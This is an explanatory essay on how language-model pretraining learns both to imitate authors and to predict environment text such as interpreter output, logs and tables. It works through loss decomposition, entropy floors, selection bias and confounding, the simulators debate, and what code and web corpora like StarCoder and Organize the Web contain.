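# Program outputs, logs and tables in language-model training: predicting an environment versus imitating an author

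## Text that no person chose token by token

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Developers train it on very large collections of text. People wrote most of the text in books and on websites, but part of any large collection was produced by programs, such as interpreter output, server logs and tables generated from a database. No person chose the words of this text one by one. To predict it well, a model has to predict how a program or some other process behaves, which is different from imitating a writer, even though the training procedure treats both kinds of text the same way.

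A short session with the Python interpreter contains both sorts of text. In an example from the Python documentation, a small module defines a function, `factorial(n)`, that multiplies together the whole numbers from 1 to n.

```
>>> factorial(5)                        person
120                                     interpreter
>>> factorial(-1)                       person
Traceback (most recent call last):      interpreter
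    ...                                 documentation writer
ValueError: n must be >= 0              interpreter
```

A person typed the two calls. The interpreter printed the `>>>` prompts, `120`, and an error report when the person gave it a negative number. A writer's only change was to replace some lines of the report with three dots. In the Python documentation, *An Informal Introduction to Python* explains that text after a prompt is input and a line without a prompt is output. The Copy button there applies this rule automatically, removing the prompts and the output. Pasted forum posts and raw logs often have no such clear boundary between what a person typed and what a program printed.

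The interpreter's lines are *environment text*, which a program, an instrument or some other process produces without a writer choosing each token. The typed calls are *author text*, whose tokens a person or an agent chose.

### Imitation, dynamics and world models

Pretraining is the first large stage of training a language model. At every position in the corpus, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, based on the preceding text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. In a recorded interpreter session, the targets include both program output, such as `120` after `factorial(5)`, and whatever the person typed at the next prompt.

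Imitation learning is a separate tradition that developed around robots and vehicles. A learner receives demonstrations, which are records of an actor's choices, and fits a policy, a rule that would make the same choices in the same circumstances. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes a policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking an action a given the history h and the task g. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, only raises the probability of the demonstrated actions. In the session, the demonstrator is the person at the keyboard, who tries an ordinary case and then one that should fail. A learner could pick up that habit of testing from many such sessions. It would pick up bad habits just as readily, because cloning aims to match the demonstrator and, as Zhu notes, has no explicit mechanism for doing better. If the records come from many people,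 the learner ends up with a blend of their policies.

Predicting the interpreter's lines instead requires a model of the environment's dynamics, the rule that gives what the environment does after an action. The typed command is the action, the printed reply is the observation, and a dynamics model estimates p(o | h, a), the probability of observation o given the history h and the action a. This estimate leaves out the task g because the person's goal matters a great deal for predicting the next command but hardly at all for predicting the reply. For example, `factorial(5)` gives 120 regardless of why the person ran it.

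A command's output can show much less than what the command did. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate software environments, gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the state of the machine but may print nothing informative. A model can predict that output with little trouble. It is harder to predict a directory listing perhaps twenty lines later, when the model has to leave out the deleted file.

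Here, a world model means a learned model that predicts an environment's next state or output from its history and an action. (Zhu uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with prediction or decisions.) The survey *World Models* (2026) traces the idea to an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Modern researchers usually have in mind the version in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which built an agent for a car-racing game out of separately trained parts. They recorded 10,000 runs in which the car's controls moved at random. One network learned to compress each frame of the game, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame from the current one and the action.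 A controller with 867 adjustable numbers, compared with several million in the predictive parts, then learned to drive. Only the controller had access to the reward. The agent averaged 906 points over 100 trials, where 900 counts as solving the game. In a second game, they trained an agent entirely inside the learned model and then transferred it to the real game.

The steering in those 10,000 runs was random, so a model trained to imitate it would also have steered at random. The runs were still good records of how the car and track respond, because the same rules govern the car however it is steered.

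Ha and Schmidhuber used separate networks to predict the environment and to choose actions. A language model does both with one network. Zhu points out that when an interaction is written as a single string of tokens, ordinary next-token prediction trains both the policy and the dynamics, because the same loss applies to the agent's tokens and the environment's.

Learning theorists often treat every token as an action, whether a person or a program produced it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), the environment only appends each token to the text so far, so next-token prediction is behaviour cloning. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) likewise treats this kind of sequence modelling as a special case of imitation learning. The mathematics is sound, and for a question such as how errors build up over a long sequence, it makes no difference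 who produced which token. But the "expert" here is whatever process generated the data, including the interpreter, so the word no longer implies that the expert could have acted otherwise. The distinction between chosen tokens and program output matters in practice once someone uses the model. If the model has learned to type `factorial(-1)`, it can type that into a real interpreter, which will run it. If the model also writes the interpreter's reply, it has made up a result, possibly a correct one, without running anything.

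### Three kinds of environment text

**Rule-bound output** is text that a program computes from its input by fixed rules. Examples include interpreter results, compiler errors and execution traces (step-by-step records of the lines a program runs and the values of its variables). Given the program, the input and enough of the machine's state, there is one correct continuation, which a reader could in principle work out by hand, except for timings, memory addresses and random numbers.

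Text produced by a fixed rule can still be hard to predict. Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) considers a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes. For large primes, no known practical method can do this on ordinary computers. Yudkowsky grants that no model will manage it at that size, but argues that the training objective keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the level of skill needed to produce the text. The essay does not settle how much of that improvement a real network can achieve. If the primes came first, the model would only have to multiply to predict the product, so the difficulty of predicting rule-bound text depends heavily on what comes before it.

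**Templated records**, such as server logs, sports tables and weather records, present measured or recorded facts in fixed wording. A model can soon learn the wording, but the values come from outside the text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report from Alibaba's language-model group on a model that predicts what software environments return, includes a sample terminal session in which a command starts to copy a code repository from the internet. After an empty action and a three-second wait, the terminal shows a progress report of 32,841 objects, 12.76 mebibytes and 8.53 mebibytes per second. The number of objects depends on the repository, and the speed depends on the network connection at that moment. A model cannot work out 8.53 from the preceding lines, so the best it can do is spread its probability over plausible speeds.

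But much of the rest of such a record is constrained. The object count appears again two lines later and can be copied. In a football table, a reader who knows a team's wins and draws can calculate its points. A templated record therefore tends to mix values that nobody could infer with values that follow strictly from them, sometimes in neighbouring columns.

**Model-generated text** is the output of another language model, such as a chatbot's answer pasted into a web page. No person, fixed rule or measurement determined the words. The model sampled them from a distribution it learned largely from human writing, in response to a prompt that the page may not include. This kind of environment text is the closest to author text, because a learner that predicts it well has in effect copied another model's style. It can also look like the other kinds. When a language model stands in for a terminal,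 as in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, its predictions become the observations in the continuing session, and the transcript appears to contain interpreter output although no interpreter ran.

### Testing for a chooser

Human choices shape even the plainest machine output. A programmer wrote `factorial` and worded its error message, someone decided to run it with a negative number, and someone thought the result worth publishing. We can sort most such cases by asking whether, given everything before a token, someone chose that token. This holds the program, the command and the output so far fixed, and asks only whether a person or agent could have put something else at that point.

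No person chose the `120` in the documentation's example, even if a person typed the digits. The example comes from a chapter on doctest, a Python tool that finds sessions in documentation, runs them again and checks that the output is exactly as shown. An author who types the expected result by hand therefore has to type what the program prints, or the check will fail.

The error message is harder to classify. In an ordinary session, the programmer has already chosen the wording, and nobody chooses anything when the message prints. If the program's source appears earlier in the text, a model can copy the message from there. In the documentation's own file, though, the sample session is in the comment at the top of the function, above the code that raises the error, so a model reading from the top sees the message before the code. There, "n must be >= 0" records a programmer's choice of wording,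 and the line is author text that looks like interpreter output. The same string can therefore be program output or author text, depending on what precedes it.

People who post a session choose the whole block rather than its individual tokens, but their choice still affects which outputs appear in training data. They tend to paste errors that baffled them and results that illustrate a point, while uneventful runs mostly go unpublished. A given command will therefore appear to fail far more often in forum posts than it does in everyday use. A model trained on these posts can learn a skewed picture of how the environment behaves, even though every output is genuine.

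Boilerplate, by contrast, can be written by a person but posted by a program. A maintenance bot on a code-hosting site may post the same paragraph, written entirely by a human maintainer, under thousands of stale discussions. The test counts the thousandth copy as environment text because nobody composed it for that discussion. By then, the model only has to predict whether the bot's rule applies, but the wording is still a sample of one maintainer's prose, repeated too many times.

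By this test, ordinary writing also contains environment tokens. Yudkowsky's examples include the results section of a scientific paper and a news story about the day's events. In a results section, the scientist chooses the wording, but the numbers come from the experiment. He credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with a shorter version of the idea, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes that cast the text as a shadow.

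The test needs an added convention for model-generated text, because a language model can be the one choosing the words. The Qwen Team collected data by having software agents carry out tasks in real terminals. No person typed the commands, but an agent selected each one from many possibilities to carry out its task, so the commands are author text and the terminal's replies are environment text. Model-generated text counts as environment text when the actor receives it as a response, such as another chatbot's message or a simulated tool's output. It counts as author text when developers want the learner to reproduce it as its own behaviour. Labelling a model-written article on the open web is a judgement call when its prompt and purpose are missing.

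A model that has learned to predict a great deal of environment text may contain a partial simulator of the programs and processes behind it. To test this, researchers can run the real program on cases the model cannot have memorised and count how often the model's prediction matches the output. A correct `120` after `factorial(5)` is very weak evidence, because that pair must occur on a great many pages. A better test is to define a function named `factorial` that adds the numbers from 1 to n, and see whether the model gives 15. *MLE-World* (2026) applies a version of this method to machine-learning experiments. A fine-tuned language model reads a program and predicts its terminal output without running it, and its agreement with the real output rose from 59.4% to 62.8% when the prediction target also included three structured fields. This score could come from a rough simulator or from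 having learned what such output usually looks like. Zhu cautions that plausible sequences do not imply accurate dynamics, especially under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions, so researchers should test those conditions. Researchers can also use small classifiers called probes to look inside the network for the values of variables that the text has not yet shown.

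## How one training loss covers both imitation and environment prediction

A model that has only been pretrained must have learned any such simulator from a single loss, applied the same way to every token. Factoring the probability of a transcript shows how that loss can train a policy and a dynamics model at once.

### One sum with two kinds of term

Take a terminal session that opens with some text x, perhaps a forum poster's account of a problem. A command a₁ follows, then its output o₁, a second command a₂, its output o₂, and so on. Write hₜ for everything that comes before command aₜ. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole session is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what precedes it:

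```
p(x, a1, o1, a2, o2, ...)
    = p(x) × p(a1 | h1) × p(o1 | h1, a1)
           × p(a2 | h2) × p(o2 | h2, a2) × ...
```

Each policy term p(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that someone types this command at this point, and each dynamics term p(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the machine then returns this output. The split holds for any probability distribution, so it requires no assumptions about how people or computers work.

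Now let q be the model's estimate of p. The cross-entropy loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

```
loss = − log2 q(x)
       − [ log2 q(a1 | h1)     + log2 q(a2 | h2)     + ... ]   policy terms
       − [ log2 q(o1 | h1, a1) + log2 q(o2 | h2, a2) + ... ]   dynamics terms
```

A command or an output usually runs to several tokens, so the chain rule splits its term further into one term per token. The training program gives all these token terms equal weight and has no labels showing which belong to commands and which to outputs. Developers who later fine-tune agents can use a loss mask to drop the terms for the environment's outputs, but the mask requires labels, which scraped web pages lack.

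The person's goal is missing from the record as well. A policy written π(a | h, g) depends on the task g, and a transcript seldom states it. Fitting the policy terms therefore gives the model an average over goals, weighted by how likely each goal is given the session so far:

```
p(a | h) = sum over g of  p(g | h) × π(a | h, g)
```

Splitting the probabilities this way does not imply that the network has separate parts for people and machines. Both kinds of term adjust the same weights. A model can often tell from a `>>>` prompt that a person is about to type, but this knowledge lowers the loss only by improving next-token prediction. The two kinds of term also train some of the same abilities. Someone who has just seen "No module named numpy" will probably install numpy next, so a model has to interpret the error message to predict the command.

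### The floor under each dynamics term

*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes next-token loss, in information-theoretic terms, as compression of the token process. If the model gives an outcome probability q, its loss on that outcome is −log₂ q bits, which is about how much space a compression program using the model's probabilities needs to store it. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

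The average cost of an output has two parts:

```
average cost of o = H(o | h, a) + KL(p ‖ q)
```

H is the entropy, the loss that remains even when the model's probabilities match the true ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the additional loss when they differ, and it is never negative. Training can reduce only KL, so the loss cannot fall below the entropy, which varies enormously from one piece of environment text to the next.

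The Python command `print(sum(range(10)))` prints 45, because `range(10)` runs from 0 to 9. The command fully determines the output, so the lowest possible loss is zero. A model that can execute the line and gives 45 a probability of 99% has a loss of about 0.014 bits. A model that knows only that a two-digit number is coming, and spreads its probability evenly over the 90 possibilities, has a loss of 6.5 bits. A model that thinks the range includes 10 will expect 55, and if it leaves 1% for the right answer, its loss is 6.6 bits. Training on this token can therefore teach addition and the Python convention that `range` excludes its endpoint, but it cannot teach the model to reach the answer by calculation, because a memorised answer lowers the loss just as well.

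The next example is a hash. Git, the program most developers use to keep successive versions of their code, identifies each saved version (a commit) by a string of 40 hexadecimal digits. It computes the string with a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into a short string that looks random. Each digit has 16 possible values, so it carries 4 bits of information for a reader without the repository, and the whole hash carries 160. Training on hashes can teach the format. A reader who expected any 40 characters from a standard keyboard would need about 263 bits, so learning that only hexadecimal digits occur saves about 103. Beyond the format, there is nothing general to learn. Each hash still shifts the weights towards predicting its own digits, but the shifts from different hashes mostly cancel out. If one hash recurs often enough, the network may memorise it, but that doesn't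 help it predict the next one.

A reader with the repository could in principle compute the hash and predict it with zero loss. If the reader knew every detail of a commit except the second, out of 86,400 in a known day, when the programmer made it, the entropy floor would be 16.4 bits. To reach that floor, the reader would have to hash up to 86,400 candidates before predicting the first digit. The entropy floor does not account for computation, and a language model has a fixed and fairly small amount of it per token.

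A product description on a shop's web page lies between these cases in loss per character. Ordinary English prose carries very roughly one bit per letter for a skilled reader, against four for each digit of the hash and none for the 45, though the total for a 200-letter description is still higher than for the hash. Some of the text comes from a copywriter and some from a template filled in from a database. A model can learn a good deal from it, for instance that a jacket with taped seams is usually sold as waterproof or that the shop ends its prices in .99, but not how many jackets are in the warehouse today.

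A large loss therefore doesn't show that a model has much left to learn. The hash adds 160 bits to the sum however good the model is, while the 45, which is worth learning, adds only a few bits even before the model has learned to predict it. Ward A makes a similar point about prose in a comment on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. In a sentence saying that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya, people care whether the model can predict "Kenya", but the loss gives equal weight to predicting "capital" after "the".

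### What posted transcripts leave out

A computer can be entirely deterministic and still look random to someone who reads only its terminal. Its reply depends on a state s that includes its files, installed packages, clock and network connection, and the text shows only a fraction of this. The best possible prediction averages over the states that fit the text:

```
p(o | h, a) = sum over s of  p(s | h, a) × p(o | s, a)
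```

Suppose a session might be running any of four versions of Python, all equally likely. The loss on the output of `python --version` is two bits the first time and almost zero the second time. Seeing the version also makes later outputs that depend on it, such as the wording of an error, easier to predict. Part of the loss on a session's early lines therefore comes from uncertainty about which machine produced them.

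Theorists use the same structure for prose. In the statistical model of *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), each document has a hidden context that shifts the probabilities of its words, so a scene with friends in a bar makes "beer" or "wine" more likely. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) models a speaker and a listener who share a context, and the speaker leaves out whatever that context makes clear. Similarly, people working on their own computers don't list a directory when they already know what is in it, so the log lacks the lines that would have helped an outsider most.

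People are more likely to post failed runs than successful ones, which also skews the record. Suppose a command fails once in 100 runs, and people post one in five of the failures but only one in a thousand of the successes. Out of 100,000 runs, 200 failures and 99 successes reach the web, so the command fails in two thirds of the posted transcripts. A model that fits this corpus perfectly will expect failure 67% of the time, and further training on the same corpus won't correct this estimate. A model may partly correct for the skew by learning that forum posts show more failures than routine logs do, but it is hard to say in advance how far that carries over to an agent's own session, which may resemble neither.

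Even if people posted their transcripts without any selection, a model can learn a misleading success rate from other people's commands. During pretraining it only sees what happened when someone else typed a command, and that person often knew things about the machine that the text does not show. Suppose half of all machines have a file called `config.yaml`. Of 500 users who have the file, 200 run `cat config.yaml`, and of 500 users who don't, 10 run it by mistake. The command then succeeds in 200 of 210 transcripts, or 95%. But if a model with no other information runs the command on a randomly chosen machine, the command will succeed half the time.

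The weights p(s | h, a) in the formula count the command as evidence about the machine, which is correct for other people's transcripts. But when the model issues a command knowing only h, the right weights are p(s | h). Statisticians call this mismatch confounding. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing-game recordings were not confounded because the steering was random and so carried no information about the track. In the invented examples, selection makes commands look too likely to fail, while confounding makes them look too likely to work. Which effect is larger will depend on the command and the corpus.

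Neither distortion affects an output that the visible text determines. If h and a determine o, every genuine transcript with that h and a shows the same o, whoever typed the command and whatever made them post it. For example, `print(sum(range(10)))` prints 45 on a help forum and everywhere else. So what the model learns from tokens with a floor of zero also transfers most safely from other people's commands to its own. Selection still affects which programs the model sees, probably far more beginners' loops than rare library calls, but it cannot make the outputs wrong.

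### Does a hard objective make a capable model?

For some tokens, the lowest possible loss is zero, but a model can't reach it in practice. Yudkowsky's essay focuses on these tokens to answer a common argument that a model trained to predict human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. Besides the list of products and their prime factors, he describes a list of pairs in which each hash comes before its plaintext, the original input. Whoever made the list started from the plaintext and could hash it in an instant. To predict the plaintext, a model has to run the hash function backwards, which good hash functions are designed to prevent.

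If the plaintext is a password of eight random lower-case letters, a reader who cannot break the hash has a loss of 37.6 bits. For practical purposes only one such password will match the hash, so the lowest possible loss is zero, but a reader may have to test all 209 billion candidates to reach it. The 37.6 bits come from missing computation, whereas the 160 bits for the commit hash came from missing information, and the loss figure alone is not enough to distinguish the two causes.

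Yudkowsky also gives less artificial examples. Scientists get the numbers in a results section by running their experiment, but someone predicting those numbers from the methods section would have to know how the experiment would turn out. Making a mistake takes no skill, but predicting it requires knowing the writer well enough to expect it. A writer may also spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Yudkowsky concludes that these models have a harder task than being a human, that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do, and that they are predictors rather than imitators or simulators.

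In a reply to the essay, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit agrees that predicting the internet remains useful practice beyond human level, but he rejects the comparison with being a human. He argues that part of what a brain does is predict its own sensory input, and that with unlimited resources this task is as open-ended as predicting text. For instance, physicists who analyse particle collisions have to model an extremely complicated process to predict what their detectors will show. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also compares text prediction to predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensation.

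Kulveit's more important objection is that we can infer very little about what a limited system will do from the objective it was trained on. The human drive to predict leads some people to try to forecast lottery numbers, without success. Brains and networks both have limited computation, so a model will use it where a small amount greatly improves accuracy. Random human errors are hardly worth predicting, but systematic ones may be, and the simplest way to predict them is often to reproduce the process that causes them.

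Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, illustrates the gap between objective and ability with a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a trained player that wins only a third of the time has learned nothing. The lowest possible loss for predicting the opponent's move is zero bits, while this player's loss remains at log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

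Christiano also asks how a model acquires the ability it has. It might work out how a news story ends and use that to predict the text, or it might predict how a person would reason about the story step by step, and so rely on that person's reasoning. Both are possible with program output. A model could learn to produce 45 directly from many recorded outputs, or from tutorials in which somebody adds up the numbers line by line.

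In a separate exchange in the same thread, a commenter called titotal objects that a model trained on human chess games would learn to play like a human, and that Stockfish, a chess program built to win, would crush it. Tom Shlomi answers that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the winner's name comes before the moves, then a prompt announcing a win for White should lead the model to produce better moves than any in the records. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the games that White wins are also games in which Black blunders. The announcement changes the model's predictions for both players, and a real opponent may not blunder. The `config.yaml` example has the same problem.

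Yudkowsky is right that the skill of the people who wrote the training text doesn't limit what the loss rewards, and Kulveit and Christiano both agree with him on this point. How skilled a given network becomes has to be measured. Environment text is useful for this because people often know the lowest loss a model could achieve on it. If a short program has only one possible output and a model's loss on that output is three bits, all three bits were avoidable. For a novel or a forum argument, nobody can say how much of the loss was avoidable.

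### Simulators and the characters they produce

A user can generate text with a model that predicts the next token by repeatedly sampling a token from its prediction and adding it to the text. In the influential 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argues that a model trained only to predict text is a simulator, a general rule for how texts continue. The characters and things that appear in the generated text are *simulacra*. Janus distinguishes simulators from the kinds of advanced AI that, as Scott Alexander explains on his blog Astral Codex Ten, earlier writers had mostly expected: agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions.

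The same physical laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, and a wrong answer is the student's mistake, not the laws'. Similarly, a model's foolish answer may belong to the character that the prompt led it to simulate. Alexander retells a story from the essay in which a user got a poor answer to a question, then got a good one by asking how a very smart AI would reply. The model was the same both times, but the second prompt began a different text. Alexander extends the idea to chatbots. He thinks a model trained on human ratings is still a simulator, but now plays a single character, the helpful assistant.

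This scheme also covers program output, though the essay discusses characters much more. janus counts things without goals among the simulacra, and says many predictions, such as the year in a timestamp, are better understood as reports on how the world is than as anyone's action. In a generated terminal session, the interpreter and the person typing are both simulacra. The simulator is the whole model q, including both policy and dynamics terms. In research on world models, "learned simulator" refers only to the dynamics terms, so the two uses are easy to confuse. For example, janus's claim that the simulator does not share its characters' goals is about all of q.

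The word "simulate" can also suggest too much about how the network works internally. A model that produces `45` doesn't have to do ten additions, since 10 × 9 / 2 gives the same result. When a hash comes before its plaintext, the model can't predict the plaintext by repeating the author's steps, because the author started with the plaintext. It is safer to say only that repeated sampling simulates a text, which leaves open how the network arrives at each prediction.

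Generated interpreters also differ from generated people in how they can go wrong. If a prompt doesn't specify a character's home town, the model can sample one, and the character then comes from there. Sampling a Python version the same way is harmless if the whole session is invented. But if the session is meant to show output from a user's real computer, that computer already has a Python version, and the sampled one may be wrong.

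## How much machine output, tabular data and templated text pretraining corpora contain

No published audit appears to count what share of a pretraining corpus's tokens came from programs. The largest recent labelling projects label whole documents, so their labels can't separate a forum post from the error log pasted into it. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, released labels for over three billion documents on 18 properties, such as educational value and the ratio of content to navigation text. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI labelled 23.6 billion web pages by subject, page type and extraction errors. The developers of most well-known models also disclose little or nothing about their data, so any estimate has to start from what the builders of open corpora report about the files they kept and discarded and the formats of the remaining pages.

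### Code corpora

The most detailed records come from code. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal et al., 2023) describes how BigCode, an open research collaboration, turned permissively licensed GitHub projects into training data for a model of the same name. Code projects contain many machine-generated files, often in JSON or YAML, two text formats for structured data. After the team removed near-duplicates, JSON took up 338 GB, more than any programming language and roughly a quarter of the total for all the file types listed.

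| File type | After deduplication (GB) | After filtering (GB) | In the training mix (GB) | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 338.34 | 5.62 | 1.00 | 0.13% |
| YAML | 28.36 | 3.76 | 1.00 | 0.13% |
| HTML | 146.76 | 29.36 | 29.36 | 3.83% |
| CSS | 22.61 | 11.93 | 3.00 | 0.39% |
| Python | 64.30 | 60.40 | 60.40 | 7.88% |

The JSON filter kept files of 50 to 5,000 characters in which more than half the characters were letters. It removed about 70% of the files but 98% of the volume, because a minority of huge files held nearly all the data. The team then cut the remainder to 1 GB so that the model would learn the format without using computation to memorise the contents.

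The kept JSON probably also differs in kind from what was removed, because a long table of measurements fails both tests and a short settings file that a programmer edited by hand passes them. So the 0.13% probably contains a good deal of human-written text, and the original 338 GB was not all machine output either.

In other steps, the team explicitly selected for human authors. Eighteen volunteers looked through samples of files with 300 different extensions and checked whether they looked like normal code written by people, as opposed to text, data or a long line of generated code. The team dropped 36 extensions as a result. Some MATLAB files contained large arrays of numbers, so the team added a filter to remove files with few letters.

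For the successor model, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, list stricter rules:

- They dropped files of more than 100,000 lines, as probable data or generated code.
- They dropped files with a phrase such as "automatically generated" in the first five lines, along with any that a standard GitHub-derived tool classed as generated.
- They dropped most files in which letters made up less than 25% of the characters.
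- They dropped files with very long stretches of encoded data, or in which such data made up more than half the text.
- They dropped JSON, YAML and plain-text files of more than 512 lines, to limit the effect of repeated tokens.
- They kept plain-text files only if the name contained "requirement" or was one of a few names such as "readme" or "notes".

The last rule excludes nearly every log saved as plain text, and any file called `output.txt`, whatever it contains. The rule on encoded data lets an isolated commit hash through, because its pattern for unbroken strings starts at 64 characters and a commit hash has 40. Finally, the team cut data formats such as JSON, XML and YAML to 8 GB.

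Bots also post in GitHub discussions, for example to report the results of a test run after each proposed change. Li and colleagues found that bot-generated threads tended to be long and full of logs and links, so they deleted comments from accounts whose names suggested a bot. This removed 17% of all events (openings, comments and closings) in the threads and left 14.7% of the threads empty. Since the bots' posts were long, their share of the text was probably higher than 17%.

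The same step removed only 3% of the threads for StarCoder2. Lozhkov and colleagues attribute most of the difference to pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code and attract many bots. They handled pull requests separately and discarded the ones that bots had opened. The 17% therefore depends on the mixture of discussions in the corpus, and a different mixture could contain far more or far less bot text.

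Logs that people paste into a discussion mostly stay in the data, though both teams shortened any comment over 100 lines by cutting the middle and keeping the last 20 lines. In a pasted build log, this preserves the first commands and the final error but can remove the lines that connect them. Both teams also redacted IP addresses, passwords and keys, so a surviving log may differ from what the machine printed.

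### Notebooks and compiler output

Jupyter notebooks are the main place where these corpora keep program output on purpose. A notebook consists of text cells and code cells, and stores what each code cell printed underneath it. Li and colleagues converted notebooks both to ordinary scripts and to a format they call structured, which keeps text, code and output in order, with special markers between them and another marker for a cell that printed nothing.

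Structured notebooks made up 6 GB, or 0.78%, of StarCoder's training data. They made up 14.74 billion, or 1.6%, of the 913.23 billion unique tokens used to train the largest StarCoder2 model. Both figures include the notebooks' text and code, so outputs account for only part of each.

The structured version also loses some output. When code cells follow one another with no text between them, the conversion joins them and keeps only the last cell's output. For example, if one cell prints the number of rows in a table, the next deletes the rows with missing values and a third prints the number again, a model would see all three pieces of code but only the final count. The first count would have made the final one easier to predict by giving an upper limit. People can also run notebook cells out of order, so a stored output may not follow from the code above it.

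StarCoder2's data includes a second set of notebooks, from the data-science site Kaggle, which came without outputs. Many of them load a data file, and Lozhkov and colleagues were able to download that file for 8.6% of the notebooks. They put some program output back into these notebooks by adding a printed summary of the table at the start, with its column names, data types and four sample rows. A model normally can't see the data file, so the summary gives it much of what it needs to predict how later commands will behave.

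The team also compiled about four million solutions to programming problems into LLVM code, a low-level language that many compilers use as an intermediate step. Half of the resulting pairs put the source code first, so the output that follows is determined by the source and the compiler's version and settings. The other half put the output first, and the source is then less predictable because compilation removes comments and layout. Counting both source and output, the pairs make up about 6 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the corpus.

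Structured notebooks and compiler pairs together make up 2.3% of StarCoder2's unique tokens, and much of that is author text. The corpus also includes a few gigabytes of data files and whatever output people pasted into the 41 billion tokens of issues, pull requests and Stack Overflow answers. Even a code corpus therefore probably contains little program output that its builders deliberately kept.

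### Web pages

Most open web corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of it into 24 page formats. They had a large language model label 100,000 pages, trained a much smaller classifier on those labels, and used it to label the whole sample.

Two of the formats are directly relevant to environment text. *Structured Data*, at 2.1%, covers pages that contain many similarly structured entries, such as tables, datasheets, glossaries, and JSON or CSV files. *Content Listing*, at 7.9%, covers pages that mainly help visitors navigate, such as product catalogues and search results. Product pages add 11.5%, though copywriters wrote much of their text. Personal blogs, the largest format, make up 22.9%.

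These shares were measured after rule-based filters and deduplication had reduced the sample from about 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion, so the original pages may have had a quite different mixture. Further filtering with FineWeb-Edu, which ranks pages by educational value, raised Structured Data to 2.8% and lowered Content Listing to 5.2%. A filter from the DCLM project left Structured Data nearly unchanged at 1.8% but cut Content Listing to 1.6%. Both filters more than doubled the share of technical documentation, which started at 0.6%. A filter that favours explanatory text may therefore increase the share of interpreter sessions while discarding most catalogues.

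Older filters worked line by line and removed more program output. C4, a widely used corpus from 2019, kept only lines that ended in terminal punctuation. This rule would remove both typed calls, the `120` and the error message from the documentation's `factorial` session. It would keep a sports report generated from a template, because the report's lines are full sentences.

Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, counted documents containing heading marks, list markers, horizontal rules or quotation prefixes. They made up 4.0% of C4, 21.5% of the newer web corpus FineWeb, 27.2% of DCLM's corpus and 74.0% of the documents that a vision model had converted from PDF for Dolma 3. He could not regenerate seven of the ten original rows, but when he re-measured six, the three web figures barely changed and the PDF figure fell only to 69.3%. The count leaves out the characters that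 mark tables and blocks of code, and most of what it does include may be human writing. C4, FineWeb and DCLM all draw on Common Crawl, yet the share of documents with these marks varies several-fold among them. The amount of tabular text that survives probably varies with the extraction software too.

Page templates also leave fragments in the middle of ordinary writing. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) includes counts of phrases that a person wrote once and website software automatically inserted into many pages. The Norwegian Nynorsk data had 777,797 copies of a Wikipedia link that means "edit wiki text", and the Albanian data had 318,636 copies of "read more".

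### A rough estimate for a web corpus

The format shares support a rough estimate of how much of a cleaned web corpus is environment text. Under the test from the first section, a token counts as environment text if no one chose it given everything before it. The two middle columns in the table below are guesses about how often this happens.

| Page format | Share of corpus | Low guess | High guess | Environment text, as a share of the corpus |
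|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured Data | 2.1% | 50% | 100% | 1.1% to 2.1% |
| Content Listing | 7.9% | 25% | 75% | 2.0% to 5.9% |
| Product Page | 11.5% | 10% | 40% | 1.2% to 4.6% |
| All others | 78.5% | 1% | 5% | 0.8% to 3.9% |
| Total | 100% | | | about 5% to 17% |

The estimate for the last row of formats is the most doubtful. That row covers most of the corpus, so each extra percentage point of environment text there adds about 0.8 points to the total. Dates, vote counts and scores appear on almost every kind of page. The test also counts numbers that journalists copy from official reports, and a strict count of such numbers could exceed 5%.

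Classification errors matter more for rare formats. If the small classifier wrongly labeled only 1% of all other text as Structured Data, that text would make up nearly half of the category. When the large model was at least 75% confident in its label, the small classifier agreed with it 91.8% of the time on average, and 80.5% for the worst format. These figures exclude the remaining pages, about a fifth, which were harder to label. Each page is also labeled by its most prominent format, so a table inside a news article isn't counted as data, but a glossary written by a person is.

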